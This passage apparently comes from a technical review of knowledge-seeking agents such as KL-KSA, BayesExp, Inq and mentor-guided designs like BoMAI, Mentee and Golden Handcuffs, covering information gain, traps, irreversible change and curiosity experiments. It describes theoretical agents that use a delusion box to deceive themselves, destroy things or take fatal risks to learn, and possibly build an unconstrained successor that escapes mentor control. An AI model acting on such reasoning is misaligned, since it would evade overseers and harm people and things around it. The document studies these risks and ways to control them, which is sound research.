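The agent may have something to learn about the random source itself. If the box contains a coin that is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and the agent considers these equally likely, the first toss has an entropy of 0.95 bits but an expected information gain of only 0.05 bits. All the tosses together can be expected to yield at most 1 bit, the agent's total uncertainty about the coin, so the agent would study the coin for a while and then lose interest.

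A pseudorandom generator, which computes its output from a hidden starting number, is a less reassuring case. If the starting number has 64 bits, an ideal agent could learn at most 64 bits from the generator, and might work out the number from as few as eight symbols. An agent with ordinary computing power usually couldn't work it out. It might sensibly treat the output as noise, or it might keep testing theories about the starting number and count each rejected theory as progress. KL-KSA's resistance to noise, like its resistance to the digits of π, depends on exact Bayesian reasoning, and an approximation might not preserve it.

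### How far KL-KSA is from a computer program

Leike and Hutter showed that a program can eventually settle on a nearly optimal action for the Shannon agent, and their result also covers KL-KSA with a finite horizon. Exactly optimal behaviour is harder, because a program can refine its estimates of two plans forever without establishing whether they are equally good. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could settle on an exactly optimal policy if it could also consult an oracle that identifies which programs halt. They expected that this requirement could not be weakened, but left the question open.

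They also use the rescaled mixture for KL-KSA, although the KL formula is less vulnerable to the chance that a world ends. In their earlier example, using the raw probabilities throughout the formula gives the informative action α a value of 0.1 bits and the useless action β a value of zero, so KL-KSA would choose correctly in that case even without the rescaling.

Rescaling also leaves a prior that a program can approximate. A designer could instead remove the programs that cause the problem, which are those that eventually stop producing output. However, Leike and Hutter prove that, for at least one reference machine, no program can compute the resulting prior, even by revising its answers indefinitely.

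### Lending curiosity to a reward maximiser

KL-KSA ignores reward, but its method can correct AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early. Lattimore combined the two in an agent called BayesExp. If the best available plan is expected to yield more information than a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, BayesExp follows KL-KSA's policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step towards maximising reward and checks again.

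BayesExp spends a vanishing share of its time exploring as information runs out, and Lattimore proved that it is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. The theorem requires the agent's effective horizon to grow more slowly than its age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but some discount rules that make the agent increasingly far-sighted do not. Because BayesExp relies on exactly optimal plans, Leike and Hutter expected that no program could converge to its choices. They built a version that uses nearly optimal plans, to whose choices a program can converge, and showed that it is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

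BayesExp does not meet the strong standard because its reward suffers during each burst of exploration, however rare the bursts become. Cohen and colleagues avoid this with Inq, which decides at random at every step whether to explore. The more information Inq expects from an m-step expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step, up to a maximum probability of 1/(m²(m + 1)). This maximum is 1/2 for an expedition of one step, 1/12 for two steps and 1/1,100 for ten.

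Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, so to complete a ten-step expedition it has to choose it ten times in a row. Cohen and colleagues admit this may seem inefficient, but Inq has infinitely many chances to finish, and committing would make its expected reward collapse repeatedly. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its horizon stays bounded, and they suspect that no agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon.

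BayesExp and Inq explore thoroughly but still pursue a reward signal. Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward maximiser therefore applies more strongly to them than to AIXI, which may stop exploring before it discovers that a delusion box exists. BayesExp and Inq keep investigating until they can predict what the box would do, and then have a strong incentive to use it. Adding knowledge-seeking to a reward maximiser improves its performance but does not make it resist self-deception as a knowledge-seeker does.

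### When the true world is not on the list

All of these theorems assume that the true environment is one of the agent's candidates. Cohen and colleagues call this a very unassuming assumption when the candidates include every computable environment. However, KL-KSA is not computable, so a world that contains a second KL-KSA might not be among the first one's candidates.

In his thesis, Leike calls the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. To learn to predict other agents, a Bayesian agent has to give their actual policies some weight from the start. He constructed a larger class of environments that includes agents of the same kind, but used it for agents that maximise reward.

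Any knowledge-seeker that engineers could run would have a much shorter list, and the real world would almost certainly not be on it. Small examples with a fair coin show what can go wrong.

If the agent considers only deterministic sequences, the coin flips will eventually rule out every one of them. The mixture probability of the history is then zero, so Bayes' rule requires division by zero and the agent's beliefs are undefined.

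If the agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 90% of the time, its beliefs settle on whichever is closer to the truth in KL divergence. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of the 20% hypothesis are about three trillion to one. Because information gain measures progress in choosing between these hypotheses, the agent expects to learn almost nothing from further tosses and stops investigating, although its prediction is badly wrong.

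The noisy-television problem returns if the two candidates are more symmetrical. Suppose one coin lands heads 25% of the time and the other 75%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. A lead of five heads makes the agent more than 99% sure of the 75% coin, but if the coin being tossed is fair, the lead will eventually disappear and the agent will be back at even odds. The next toss is then expected to give it 0.19 bits of information, as the first toss was.

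With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, and about 80 times on average in the first 10,000 tosses. The agent's expected gains at those moments alone add up to about 15 bits, although the question was never worth more than 1 bit. Once the agent has exhausted its other experiments, it will keep tossing the coin forever. A designer could prevent this by adding a fair coin to the list, but would have to do the same for every source of noise the agent might meet.

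## 2013–2026: traps, irreversible change and the danger of exploring

Some experiments, unlike tossing a coin, change the world permanently. Orseau and his co-authors have claimed that the goal of learning as much as possible discourages such experiments, though it might seem to encourage them. Genewein and colleagues, for example, attribute to knowledge-seeking agents an "aversion to cause irreversible changes".

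The best support for this claim is a 2013 result by Orseau et al., who showed that KL-KSA, an agent that maximises expected information gain, "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps". A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which its choices no longer matter. An agent that enters one can run no more experiments, so it loses everything it could still have learned outside.

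Orseau explained to MIRI why this isn't obvious. If knowledge-seeking meant learning to predict every possible future, an agent could jump into a trap on purpose, because its observations there would be the same whatever it did and it would predict them perfectly. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of 1,024 equally likely worlds lies outside a dark cell. If it locks itself in, it can correctly predict darkness forever, but its uncertainty about the world outside stays at 10 bits. KL-KSA values only reductions in that uncertainty, so it gains nothing by locking itself in.

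The 2013 result is about the agent's own ability to keep learning. The broader claim, by analogy, is that an agent should be reluctant to destroy anything because it can't study what it has destroyed. This argument is informal, and it works only when the agent would learn more from studying the thing intact than from destroying it. Even for traps, there is still the question of what the agent does when it isn't sure whether an action leads to one.

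### A button that might be a trap

In an invented example, a knowledge-seeking agent finds a button that is a trap with probability 1/2. Pressing it reveals whether it is a trap, which gives the agent 1 bit of information. The agent can also learn 10 bits from safe experiments elsewhere, and if the button is safe, pressing it gives access to another 4 bits. The agent has plenty of time and does not discount later information.

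| Plan | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Press the button first | 1 + ½ × (10 + 4) = 8 bits |
| Never press it | 10 bits |
| Press it last | 10 + 1 + ½ × 4 = 13 bits |

The agent's aversion to traps therefore makes it run all its safe experiments first, but it then takes the irreversible step of pressing the button.

Changing the numbers does not change this pattern. If the button is a trap with probability q, the safe experiments are worth R bits and a safe button gives access to B more, then pressing last beats pressing first by qR bits. It beats never pressing by

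$$\mathrm{Ent}(q)+(1-q)B$$

bits, where Ent(q) is the agent's uncertainty about whether the button is a trap. This amount is positive unless the agent is certain that it is one. An agent that is 99% sure still expects to gain 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 bits by pressing last. With AIXI's prior the agent never becomes completely certain, because some computable world always fits the evidence and has a safe button. A person who had run out of things to investigate would have other reasons to stay alive, but this agent has none.

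The agent behaves better if it can learn whether the button is a trap without pressing it, for example by opening the casing. Inspecting the button first is worth 13 bits, against 8 for pressing it first, so the agent inspects it. If it finds a trap, it has no reason to press. But an agent that has already finished its other experiments expects 3 more bits either way, so it is indifferent between inspecting and pressing. Even a small chance of further discoveries would make it prefer inspection, though only by as much as it expected to learn from them.

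Whether the agent traps itself also depends on how often it replans. Suppose it plans ten steps at a time, has an unlimited supply of safe experiments worth 0.9 bits each, and can press a button worth 1 bit, after which it can learn nothing more. Nine experiments followed by a press are worth 9.1 bits, while ten experiments are worth 9. If the agent carries out each plan in full before making the next, it presses the button at the tenth step, because the plan doesn't count the information it loses afterwards. An agent that makes a new ten-step plan at every step always puts the press at the end of its plan, so it never presses the button.

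An impatient agent may press the button before doing the safe experiments. Suppose that, in the first button example, the 10 safe bits arrive at 0.1 bits per step for 100 steps, and the agent values each step's information at 0.9 times the previous step's. The safe experiments are then worth only about 1 bit. Pressing immediately is worth at least 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 1.45 bits, so the agent presses first.

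### Changes that leave the agent free

Most irreversible changes that worry people would not trap the agent. In a second hypothetical example, an agent can study a forest, which yields 1 bit a day forever, or dismantle it, which yields 50 bits at once and nothing afterwards. The agent keeps all its instruments either way.

If each day's information counts γ times as much as the previous day's, endless study is worth

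$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

bits. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 bits, and the agent leaves the forest standing. For γ = 0.95 it is only 20 bits, and the agent dismantles the forest at once. The two choices are equal at γ = 0.98. In other words, an agent for which information loses half its value in two weeks destroys the forest, while one for which this takes ten weeks preserves it.

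The patient agent's restraint would probably not last, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy cannot keep learning a bit a day from the forest forever. Suppose the daily yield starts at one bit and falls by 1% each day, while dismantling the forest would still reveal 50 bits. With γ = 0.99, waiting a day gains that day's yield but reduces the value of the 50 bits by 0.5. The agent studies the forest for 69 days, until the yield drops below half a bit, and then dismantles it, so it only delays the irreversible act, as in the button example.

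The agent might eventually learn through careful study everything it could learn by dismantling the forest. It would then have no reason to dismantle the forest or to preserve it. A library the agent has copied, or a species it can predict in every detail, has no further value to it. If the world contains a hundred nearly identical forests, the agent can learn most of what there is to learn from a few intact ones, so it loses little by dismantling the rest.

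So the agent's aversion to irreversible change depends on how much it still expects to learn from a thing in its present state. The aversion is strongest for things that are unique, poorly understood and more informative intact than in pieces. The animals in the forest count only as things to observe, and the agent has no reason to avoid reversible harm unless it interferes with learning.

### Optimal inside a trap

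The convergence theorems for knowledge-seekers do not rule out traps, because they compare an agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. Inside a trap every policy is equally good, so an agent that presses the button on its first step and becomes trapped meets the standard from its second step onwards, even though it has lost the 10 bits it could have learned elsewhere.

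A stricter standard compares the agent's results with the best it could have achieved from the beginning. Researchers call the difference regret and usually require it to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. No agent can guarantee this in every dangerous world. If one of two identical doors leads to a trap, whichever door the agent chooses will be the wrong one in some possible world.

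Much of the research on reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can always reach any state from any other. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, because the assumption rules out catastrophic failure. Agents that achieve low regret in environments without traps are known to fall into traps where they exist. Cohen and colleagues found that agents meeting the much weaker standard of asymptotic optimality face the same danger.

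### Curiosity killed the cat

Their theorem implies that a reward maximiser that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if the true environment satisfies their No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, no course of action in that environment has a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards for the rest of the agent's effective horizon. The assumption allows occasional perfect rewards, even infinitely many.

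The theorem is more general than its title suggests. It says that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. An event is accessible if two conditions hold:

- A recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring forever.
- From that situation, some fixed course of action would cause the event within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability.

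The alarming case is when the event is the agent's own destruction. For strongly optimal agents, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent reaches into a dangerous machine seven times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Another computable world matches the true one until the eighth attempt, which brings maximum reward forever. The agent's experiences in the two worlds are identical, so it also stops after seven attempts in the second world. The No Heaven Assumption implies that its value there stays below 1 by some fixed margin. One more attempt would have given it a value of 1, so it isn't strongly optimal in that world.

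The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so a strongly optimal agent must keep making them forever. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%, and its chance of surviving all of them is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous situation to recur with a positive long-run frequency.

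They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction. This is not the same as being safe, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became incapable of harming itself.

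One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something wonderful, but he thought flying unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem sets no deadline, so an agent could survive for a very long time before trying the fatal action. The result also depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable world, including ones whose laws change at the eighth attempt. An agent that could safely exclude such worlds would not need to test for them. In an online discussion of the paper, Cohen accepted that people can be fairly sure the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

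### Does the theorem cover knowledge-seekers?

The proof does not directly cover knowledge-seeking agents, because it defines optimality by reward. It uses a world that offers perfect rewards forever to test the agent, and a knowledge-seeker does not value those rewards. There is no exact equivalent for information, because an agent with limited uncertainty can't keep learning at a high rate forever.

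A similar argument still seems to work in deterministic worlds, although it appears to be unpublished. In this version, an archive that opens at the eighth attempt replaces the perfect rewards. An agent that stops after seven attempts never sees anything that contradicts either the true world or the world with the archive. Both keep at least their original weight in its beliefs, so the expected information from an eighth attempt never falls below a fixed minimum. If each world has a weight of at least 1/1,000, for example, that minimum is about 0.011 bits.

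The agent's other experiments can't all stay above that minimum forever, because the total surprise available in a deterministic world is finite. An agent that repeatedly carries out the most informative plan within a fixed horizon must therefore eventually make the eighth attempt, then the ninth, and so on, if the opportunity keeps recurring and each attempt fits within its horizon. If one of these attempts leads to a trap, the agent will fall into it.

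This is consistent with the 2013 result. KL-KSA gives no value to an action it knows leads to a trap, but an open-minded prior always leaves some doubt, and resolving that doubt has positive value. A reward maximiser that has to be asymptotically optimal must keep taking risks even while it has plenty of reward to lose, whereas a patient knowledge-seeker can put them off until it has little left to learn. In a world as complicated as ours, reaching that point might take longer than any machine will run, unless heavy discounting or a short horizon makes the agent act sooner.

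### Bayesian caution and its limits

Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting. Human parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child can recover from its mistakes. They accept the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

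The cryptographer Wei Dai questioned this conclusion in the online discussion. Cohen and colleagues had said it was reasonable for AIXI, a Bayesian agent, to stop exploring, so Dai asked why they didn't recommend Bayesian optimality instead of asymptotic optimality.

Cohen replied that a parented agent could itself be Bayes-optimal. He agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but said nothing guarantees it will strike the right balance. Its behaviour depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. If parents can guide the agent towards situations where it has less to lose by exploring, Cohen saw no reason not to use them.

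Dai's suggestion helps less with a knowledge-seeker, because it is already a Bayesian agent that maximises its own expected utility. Unlike AIXI, it has no safe reward to fall back on when exploring becomes risky. In the button example, the knowledge-seeker presses the button because that is the Bayes-optimal choice.

### Information gain without the knowledge-seeking goal

Another response is to use information gain to guide a reward maximiser's exploration, as Lattimore's BayesExp and Cohen's Inq do. One reason to prefer this to exploring at random is that a random explorer can miss something important forever. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and something important is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It explores at those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so it has a 29% chance of never seeing it. An agent guided by expected information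 gain can instead wait and explore when an opportunity arises. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq for worlds that keep producing new situations, such as a conversation, which never returns to exactly the same state.

But both agents choose their own experiments, and both are asymptotically optimal under the conditions of their theorems, so they must try everything. Cohen and colleagues note that this holds even in a world that violates the No Heaven Assumption. The same is true of a third agent, which uses Thompson sampling. It picks one candidate environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again.

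#### BoMAI: asking a human to explore

Cohen's later designs leave exploration to a mentor. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* introduced the first, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in 2020. BoMAI works in episodes of fixed length. In an ordinary episode, it picks the candidate environment it considers most probable and maximises the reward it would get in that environment by the end of the episode. In an exploratory episode, a human mentor chooses every action while BoMAI watches.

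At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn about its environment and the mentor's behaviour if the mentor takes over. The probability of an exploratory episode is this expected information gain multiplied by a constant, capped at 1. BoMAI uses information gain, the quantity a knowledge-seeking agent maximises, only to decide when to ask for help. It never looks for the most informative action, so a dangerous experiment takes place during exploration only if the mentor chooses to run it.

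BoMAI's expected information gain from an episode is at least the gain from exploring multiplied by the probability that it explores. That probability is proportional to the gain from exploring, so the expected gain per episode is at least proportional to the probability squared. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so the sum of these squares over all episodes has a finite expected value. The probability that BoMAI explores by calling on the mentor therefore shrinks to zero, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

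The theorem allows infinitely many exploratory episodes. If the probability of exploring in episode i were 1/i, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.6, but the mentor would still handle about 14 of the first million episodes on average and would never be finished. In practice, the operators could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would lose any guarantee of further improvement.

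#### Mentee and its experiment

Mentee, the agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, extends this idea to a single unending life. At every step it estimates how much it would learn by following the mentor for one step, two steps and so on, and its chance of deferring to the mentor depends on these estimates. With the settings in the experiment below, an expected gain of 5 bits from one step of mentoring adds 1/4 to that chance, and a gain of 10 bits or more adds 1/2, the most a single step can add. Longer periods of mentoring add less.

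Mentee also uses its estimates from recent steps. Otherwise it might begin a long period of mentoring and abandon it after the first step because that step was less informative than the ones still to come.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring shrinks to zero, and that its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof requires a bounded horizon and finite initial uncertainty, and Mentee's candidates must include the true environment and the mentor's policy. The mentor must avoid whatever disasters the designers fear, but it doesn't need to be an expert at earning reward.

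Letting the mentor act can be safer than asking the mentor to approve or block the agent's proposals. In a complicated world, a human might never happen to take some long and disastrous sequence of actions, but might also fail to recognise the danger if an agent started it. Where the mentor can reliably recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking because it interferes less with the agent's work.

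Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 10 × 10 cells. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times in four. About one cell in five held a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The agents began by assigning each cell equal probabilities of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

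Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson sampling agent and its own mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let its mentor do the dangerous exploring, deferring to it on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues report similar results with other random seeds.

The experiment shows that the design can work when the mentor knows every danger, but not how Mentee would cope with a mentor who sometimes makes mistakes, or in a world less orderly than a grid of known cell types. The agents planned only six steps ahead and used a sampling method instead of full expectimax. The comparison did not include a pure knowledge-seeker.

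Mentee's theorems do not guarantee that it will avoid traps. Its exploration is safe provided the mentor is, but when it acts on its own to maximise reward, it could misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues present Mentee as proof that an agent can match its mentor while asking for less and less help. They know of no agent with a stronger guarantee across all computable worlds to which their negative result does not apply.

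#### Golden Handcuffs: treating novelty as a danger

The most recent of these designs addresses the risk that remains when the agent acts alone. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a reward maximiser that also relies on mentors but does not use information gain. It hands control to a mentor at random moments on a preset schedule, and whenever its own expected value falls too low.

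The second trigger is the safety mechanism. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers give the agent a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, its expected value can be no higher than

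$$1-(L+1)\,p .$$

A mentor takes over when the value drops to −1 or below. For L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and stops at exactly the present moment. For example, "stop the first time the reactor door opens" would be a short program if the door could be described simply. They show that when the program is short, the agent's prior gives noticeable weight to worlds in which everything changes for the worse at that moment. If L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never cause an event with a short description until a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, so protecting against disasters with long descriptions requires an extremely pessimistic agent.

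KL-KSA most values situations in which its candidate hypotheses disagree about what will happen next, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent treats such disagreement as a reason to hand over control.

The guarantee of good performance requires a lot of mentoring. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, the chance of starting a period of mentoring at step t is t^(−1/3), and the periods grow longer over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, each period lasts about 230 steps by the millionth step, and the mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At the billionth step, their share is still about a quarter. It shrinks to zero in the long run, as the theorem requires. An agent that asked for help only when it expected to learn something might need much less mentoring.

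Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limits. The agent is not computable, and they have not yet tested an approximation. The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may be unable to reach a useful result that no mentor could achieve. The safety guarantee covers only events that the mentors never cause, and the mentors may have to take over in situations created by the agent's earlier actions. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

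## 2013–2026: what experiments with knowledge-seeking agents have shown

Nobody can run KL-KSA with every computable environment as a candidate, but a version with a short list of candidates runs on an ordinary computer. The 2013 paper by Orseau et al. that introduced the agent included "a variety of toy experiments", in which KL-KSA behaved "according to expectation". Such experiments can expose a mistake in a definition or a program, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent would behave in a world its designers had not chosen.

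More detailed results come from AIXIjs, the software Aslanides wrote for the 2016 thesis, and from the 2017 conference paper that Aslanides, Leike and Hutter based on it.

### Three knowledge-seekers in a maze

The world in these experiments is a 10 × 10 grid of walls and empty tiles, plus one tile that dispenses reward. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stay where it is. At each step it observes which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls and receives a reward, which a knowledge-seeking agent treats only as more evidence. The reward is −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser gives a reward of 100 three times in four, and only its rewards distinguish it from an empty tile.

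Full expectimax is too slow even here, so the agents use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step an agent simulates 600 futures, looking six steps ahead. The resulting plans are rough, because there are 15,625 possible sequences of six actions, even before counting the percepts that might follow them.

Aslanides gave the agents two different kinds of prior knowledge:

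- With the fixed-maze model, the agent knows where the walls are, and knows that exactly one tile is a dispenser that pays three times in four. It only has to find out which tile, so it has at most 100 hypotheses.
- With the tile-by-tile model, the agent starts without a map and learns about each tile separately. It allows for any number of dispensers, with any frequency of payment. Listing all such mazes as separate hypotheses would be impractical, because even a 6 × 6 grid of walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion layouts.

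The table gives the share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

| Agent | Fixed-maze model | Tile-by-tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA scored highest with both models, but the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of utility. Square-KSA with the tile-by-tile model visited more of the maze than KL-KSA with the fixed-maze model.

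With the fixed-maze model, a single reward proves where the dispenser is. KL-KSA's uncertainty then drops to zero, so every action has an expected information gain of 0 bits. The program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders for the rest of the run. Its scores vary widely because it finds the dispenser almost at once in some runs and only after searching most of the maze in others.

The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring at the same moment, but they stay on the dispenser because it is the only thing left that they can't predict. Its irregular rewards are worth 0.81 bits per step to Shannon-KSA. KL-KSA's lead of 11 percentage points with this model therefore comes at least partly from wandering aimlessly onto new tiles. The lead is only about 2.3 times its standard error.

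The score counts tiles rather than knowledge, so a KL-KSA that happened to find the dispenser in its first few steps could finish with a low score even though it would have learned everything its model allowed it to learn.

With the tile-by-tile model, finding one dispenser gives no information about the other tiles, so KL-KSA keeps exploring. It visited more than 90% of the maze on average in the first 100 steps. It also never becomes certain that a tile is empty. After n visits to a tile without a reward, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a reward on the next visit, so repeated visits still yield a little information.

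*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* illustrates this with a single run. KL-KSA found the dispenser within about 36 steps, ignored the reward, and by step 172 was exploring elsewhere. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still refining its estimates for tiles it had already visited. The goal does not fully explain this behaviour, because Aslanides's reward maximiser also sometimes left the dispenser when it used the tile-by-tile model, which gave it good reason to expect other dispensers.

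#### The noisy tile

Aslanides also built a maze to exploit the entropy-seekers' weakness. A tile beside the starting position produced a random percept at every step, drawn from a set so large that each percept was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stayed on the tile and explored almost none of the maze, while KL-KSA explored it normally.

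The noise in this run was designed to be strong enough to distract an entropy-seeker, so the run doesn't show how much noise that takes. The ordinary maze is more informative on this point, because its dispenser distracted the entropy-seekers even though the designer intended it as a source of reward.

### Problems with the measurements

Each figure in the table is based on 50 runs in the same maze. The standard deviations reflect chance in the agents' planning and the dispenser's payments, so they do not show how the results would vary between mazes.

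Shannon-KSA's low score with the tile-by-tile model may be due more to the planner than to the agent's goal. Tree search needs the highest and lowest possible utility to scale its estimates, but the Shannon utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides chose one arbitrarily. After 98 visits to an empty tile, the agent still assigns a 1% probability to a reward there, and observing one would be worth 6.6 bits. The agent pursues such unlikely rewards if the chosen limit is too low, and the search barely distinguishes good plans from bad ones if it is too high. Square-KSA avoids the problem because its utility always lies between −1 and 0.

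KL-KSA's best result also has a weakness, because with the tile-by-tile model the program does not calculate the true information gain. Instead, it rescales the tiles' probabilities of being dispensers so that they add up to 1, and uses the entropy of the result. Aslanides considers this reasonable because the agent is certain about walls and traps once it has observed them. But the rescaling discards some of what the agent knows. The entropy is the same whether every tile has a 50% chance of being a dispenser or a 1% chance, although an agent that has reached 1% knows much more about the maze.

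Aslanides was puzzled that, with the fixed-maze model, both entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than a Bayesian reward maximiser with the same prior, horizon and search budget. They had found the dispenser and stayed there because its output was noisy. Aslanides expected the reward maximiser to do at least as well as any other agent with the same beliefs, and considered whether the planner finds noise more easily than reward or the program contains a bug. Both explanations seemed implausible, and giving the reward maximiser 2,000 simulated futures per step produced a similar result.

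The choice of maze could partly explain this puzzle. A Bayesian reward maximiser is optimal on average over all the dispenser positions it considers possible, but these runs tested only one position, in a corner. Whatever its cause, the puzzle is a reason to be cautious about small differences between agents in these experiments.

KL-KSA also takes a lot of computation. When it plans, it recalculates the entropy of its beliefs at every simulated step, so with an explicit list of hypotheses, doubling the list can quadruple the work, while the reward maximiser's work only doubles. A web demonstration with 100 hypotheses takes seconds, but the method could not handle a list long enough to describe a realistic world.

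### Curiosity in neural networks

To go beyond small grids, researchers train neural networks to estimate how much an agent is learning. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, closely resembles KL-KSA. A network predicts what will follow each action, and the agent keeps a probability distribution over the network's internal settings. After each step, the agent updates this distribution and receives a bonus equal to the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. VIME normally adds this bonus to an outside reward, so its agent is not a pure knowledge-seeker.

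A method that needs less computation, in the tradition of Schmidhuber's earliest curious machines, gives the agent a bonus whenever the network's prediction is wrong. Prediction error differs from information gain, however. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin without knowing it is fair, and starts by considering every bias equally likely. Its first toss is expected to yield 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the next toss is expected to yield only 0.007 bits, but the agent's surprise at the result is still 1 bit, the same as on the first toss.

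In the usual example, an agent that seeks prediction error has a television with a remote control. Each button press brings up a random picture, so the agent can keep earning a bonus by pressing the button. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze in 2018 and found that the television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

This television is a practical version of the delusion box with a random program. The agent triggers the input itself, the input scores highly on the agent's measure of success, and the agent learns nothing about the rest of the world while it watches. The main difference is that the television doesn't stand between the agent and the rest of its environment, so the agent can look away.

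An agent that calculated information gain exactly would soon stop watching random pictures. An agent that estimates it with a neural network might take longer, because the network keeps adjusting to the pictures as it trains on them, and an imperfect estimator could count each adjustment as learning. Whether a learned version of information gain resists noise therefore depends on the estimator.

Researchers did test this with some later methods. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2022) describes a bonus for information about a hidden variable that the agent's network uses to predict what happens next. The method matched and often beat its competitors on simulated robots and video games that were mostly deterministic, and the experiments also covered tasks with random transitions. But this bonus measures what a step reveals about the hidden variable, whereas KL-KSA's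 utility measures what the step reveals about which environment is the true one.

### Information gain compared with other kinds of curiosity

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison without neural networks. Their agents explored artificial worlds of 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors, and pursued one of six goals, including information gain, surprise and novelty. Information gain was how much a step changed the agent's estimates of where each action leads, surprise was how improbable the step was, and novelty was how rare the resulting state was. The main comparison used five classes of world, with 50 examples of each, and lasted 2,000 steps.

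Surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents behaved differently in worlds with a random room, where an action sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring state. The surprise-seekers tended to stay in the room after they had learned enough about it, as the theory of entropy-seeking agents would predict, and so visited the other states unevenly. The information-seekers were less affected.

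Gruaz and colleagues then extended the comparison to 135 variants of these worlds. Information-seekers did best on average at discovering every state and building an accurate model, while novelty-seekers visited the states most evenly. An agent that weighted information gain and novelty equally came close to the best performance on all three measures. These results support using information gain to guide exploration, and they cover far more worlds than the single maze in Aslanides's thesis.

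The ranking still depended heavily on the world. One class of worlds contained a "sink", a room with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it, so an agent could enter from many places but had to find its way back out. Information-seekers kept entering the sink because their objective favoured trying every available action. Novelty-seekers, which favoured rarely visited states, discovered the rest of the world faster.

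The sink does not contradict the theorem of Orseau et al. that KL-KSA avoids traps, because an agent can leave the sink and so loses only time by falling in. The agents also plan differently from KL-KSA. They treat the information gain of each transition as fixed while they plan, as though repeating an experiment would be as informative as doing it the first time, and they choose their actions partly at random. Still, the result shows that a plausible approximation of a knowledge-seeker can spend much of its time in places that a more far-sighted agent would avoid.

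#### Scoring agents that had other goals

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded agents playing three Atari games and Minecraft, for a total of 2.1 billion steps, and calculated afterwards how much information each agent had gained. None of the agents had trained on that measure. Some had pursued the game's score or curiosity bonuses, and others had acted at random or done nothing.

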